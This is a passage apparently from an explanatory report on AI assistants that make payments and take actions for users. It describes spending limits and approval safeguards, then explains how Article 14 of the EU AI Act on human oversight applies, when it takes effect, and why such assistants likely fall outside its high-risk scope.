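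Spending limits and automatic checks seem especially promising because they require no reading or listening at the moment of payment. But the user must be able to set the limits herself. She might also choose to have a relative approve large payments, though this would somewhat reduce her privacy and independence. None of the studies described here tested these arrangements.

### What EU law requires

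The European Union's AI Act contains a rule about human oversight, Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
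- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use, which should mean that a gate designed for an office isn't automatically good enough for a car. But the article sets no detection rate, so it is unclear whether a gate that catches one error in five counts as effective. Being aware of over-reliance may not help much, because it could make a driver warier and lead them to refuse more requests of every kind.

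When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the law requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by EU safety law, covered by Annex I. AI in the second group counts as high-risk only if the product has to undergo an outside assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a *safety component* of it.

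An assistant that pays invoices and moves meetings will probably fall into neither group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI that serves only for user assistance or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rule out purely financial loss as a form of endangerment. On that reading, sending 480 euros to the wrong Klein doesn't count. Lane assistance can count, because a fault could steer the car into a collision, and so might a voice assistant that could switch off the headlights at night. (The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and the Commission wrote them before the July amendment.)

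Article 14 would not apply directly even to a voice assistant that was a safety component of a car. Annex I, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists the rules for approving motor vehicles in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products covered by that section, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Its requirements can apply to cars only through the vehicle rules.

Article 14 is also written for professional users. It requires companies to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its "deployer" assign people to oversee it. The Act's definition of "deployer", included in the annotated text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a woman using an assistant to pay her own invoice on the way to work. A courier company that gave its drivers the same assistant would be a deployer, but Article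 14 would help the drivers only if the assistant qualified as high-risk.
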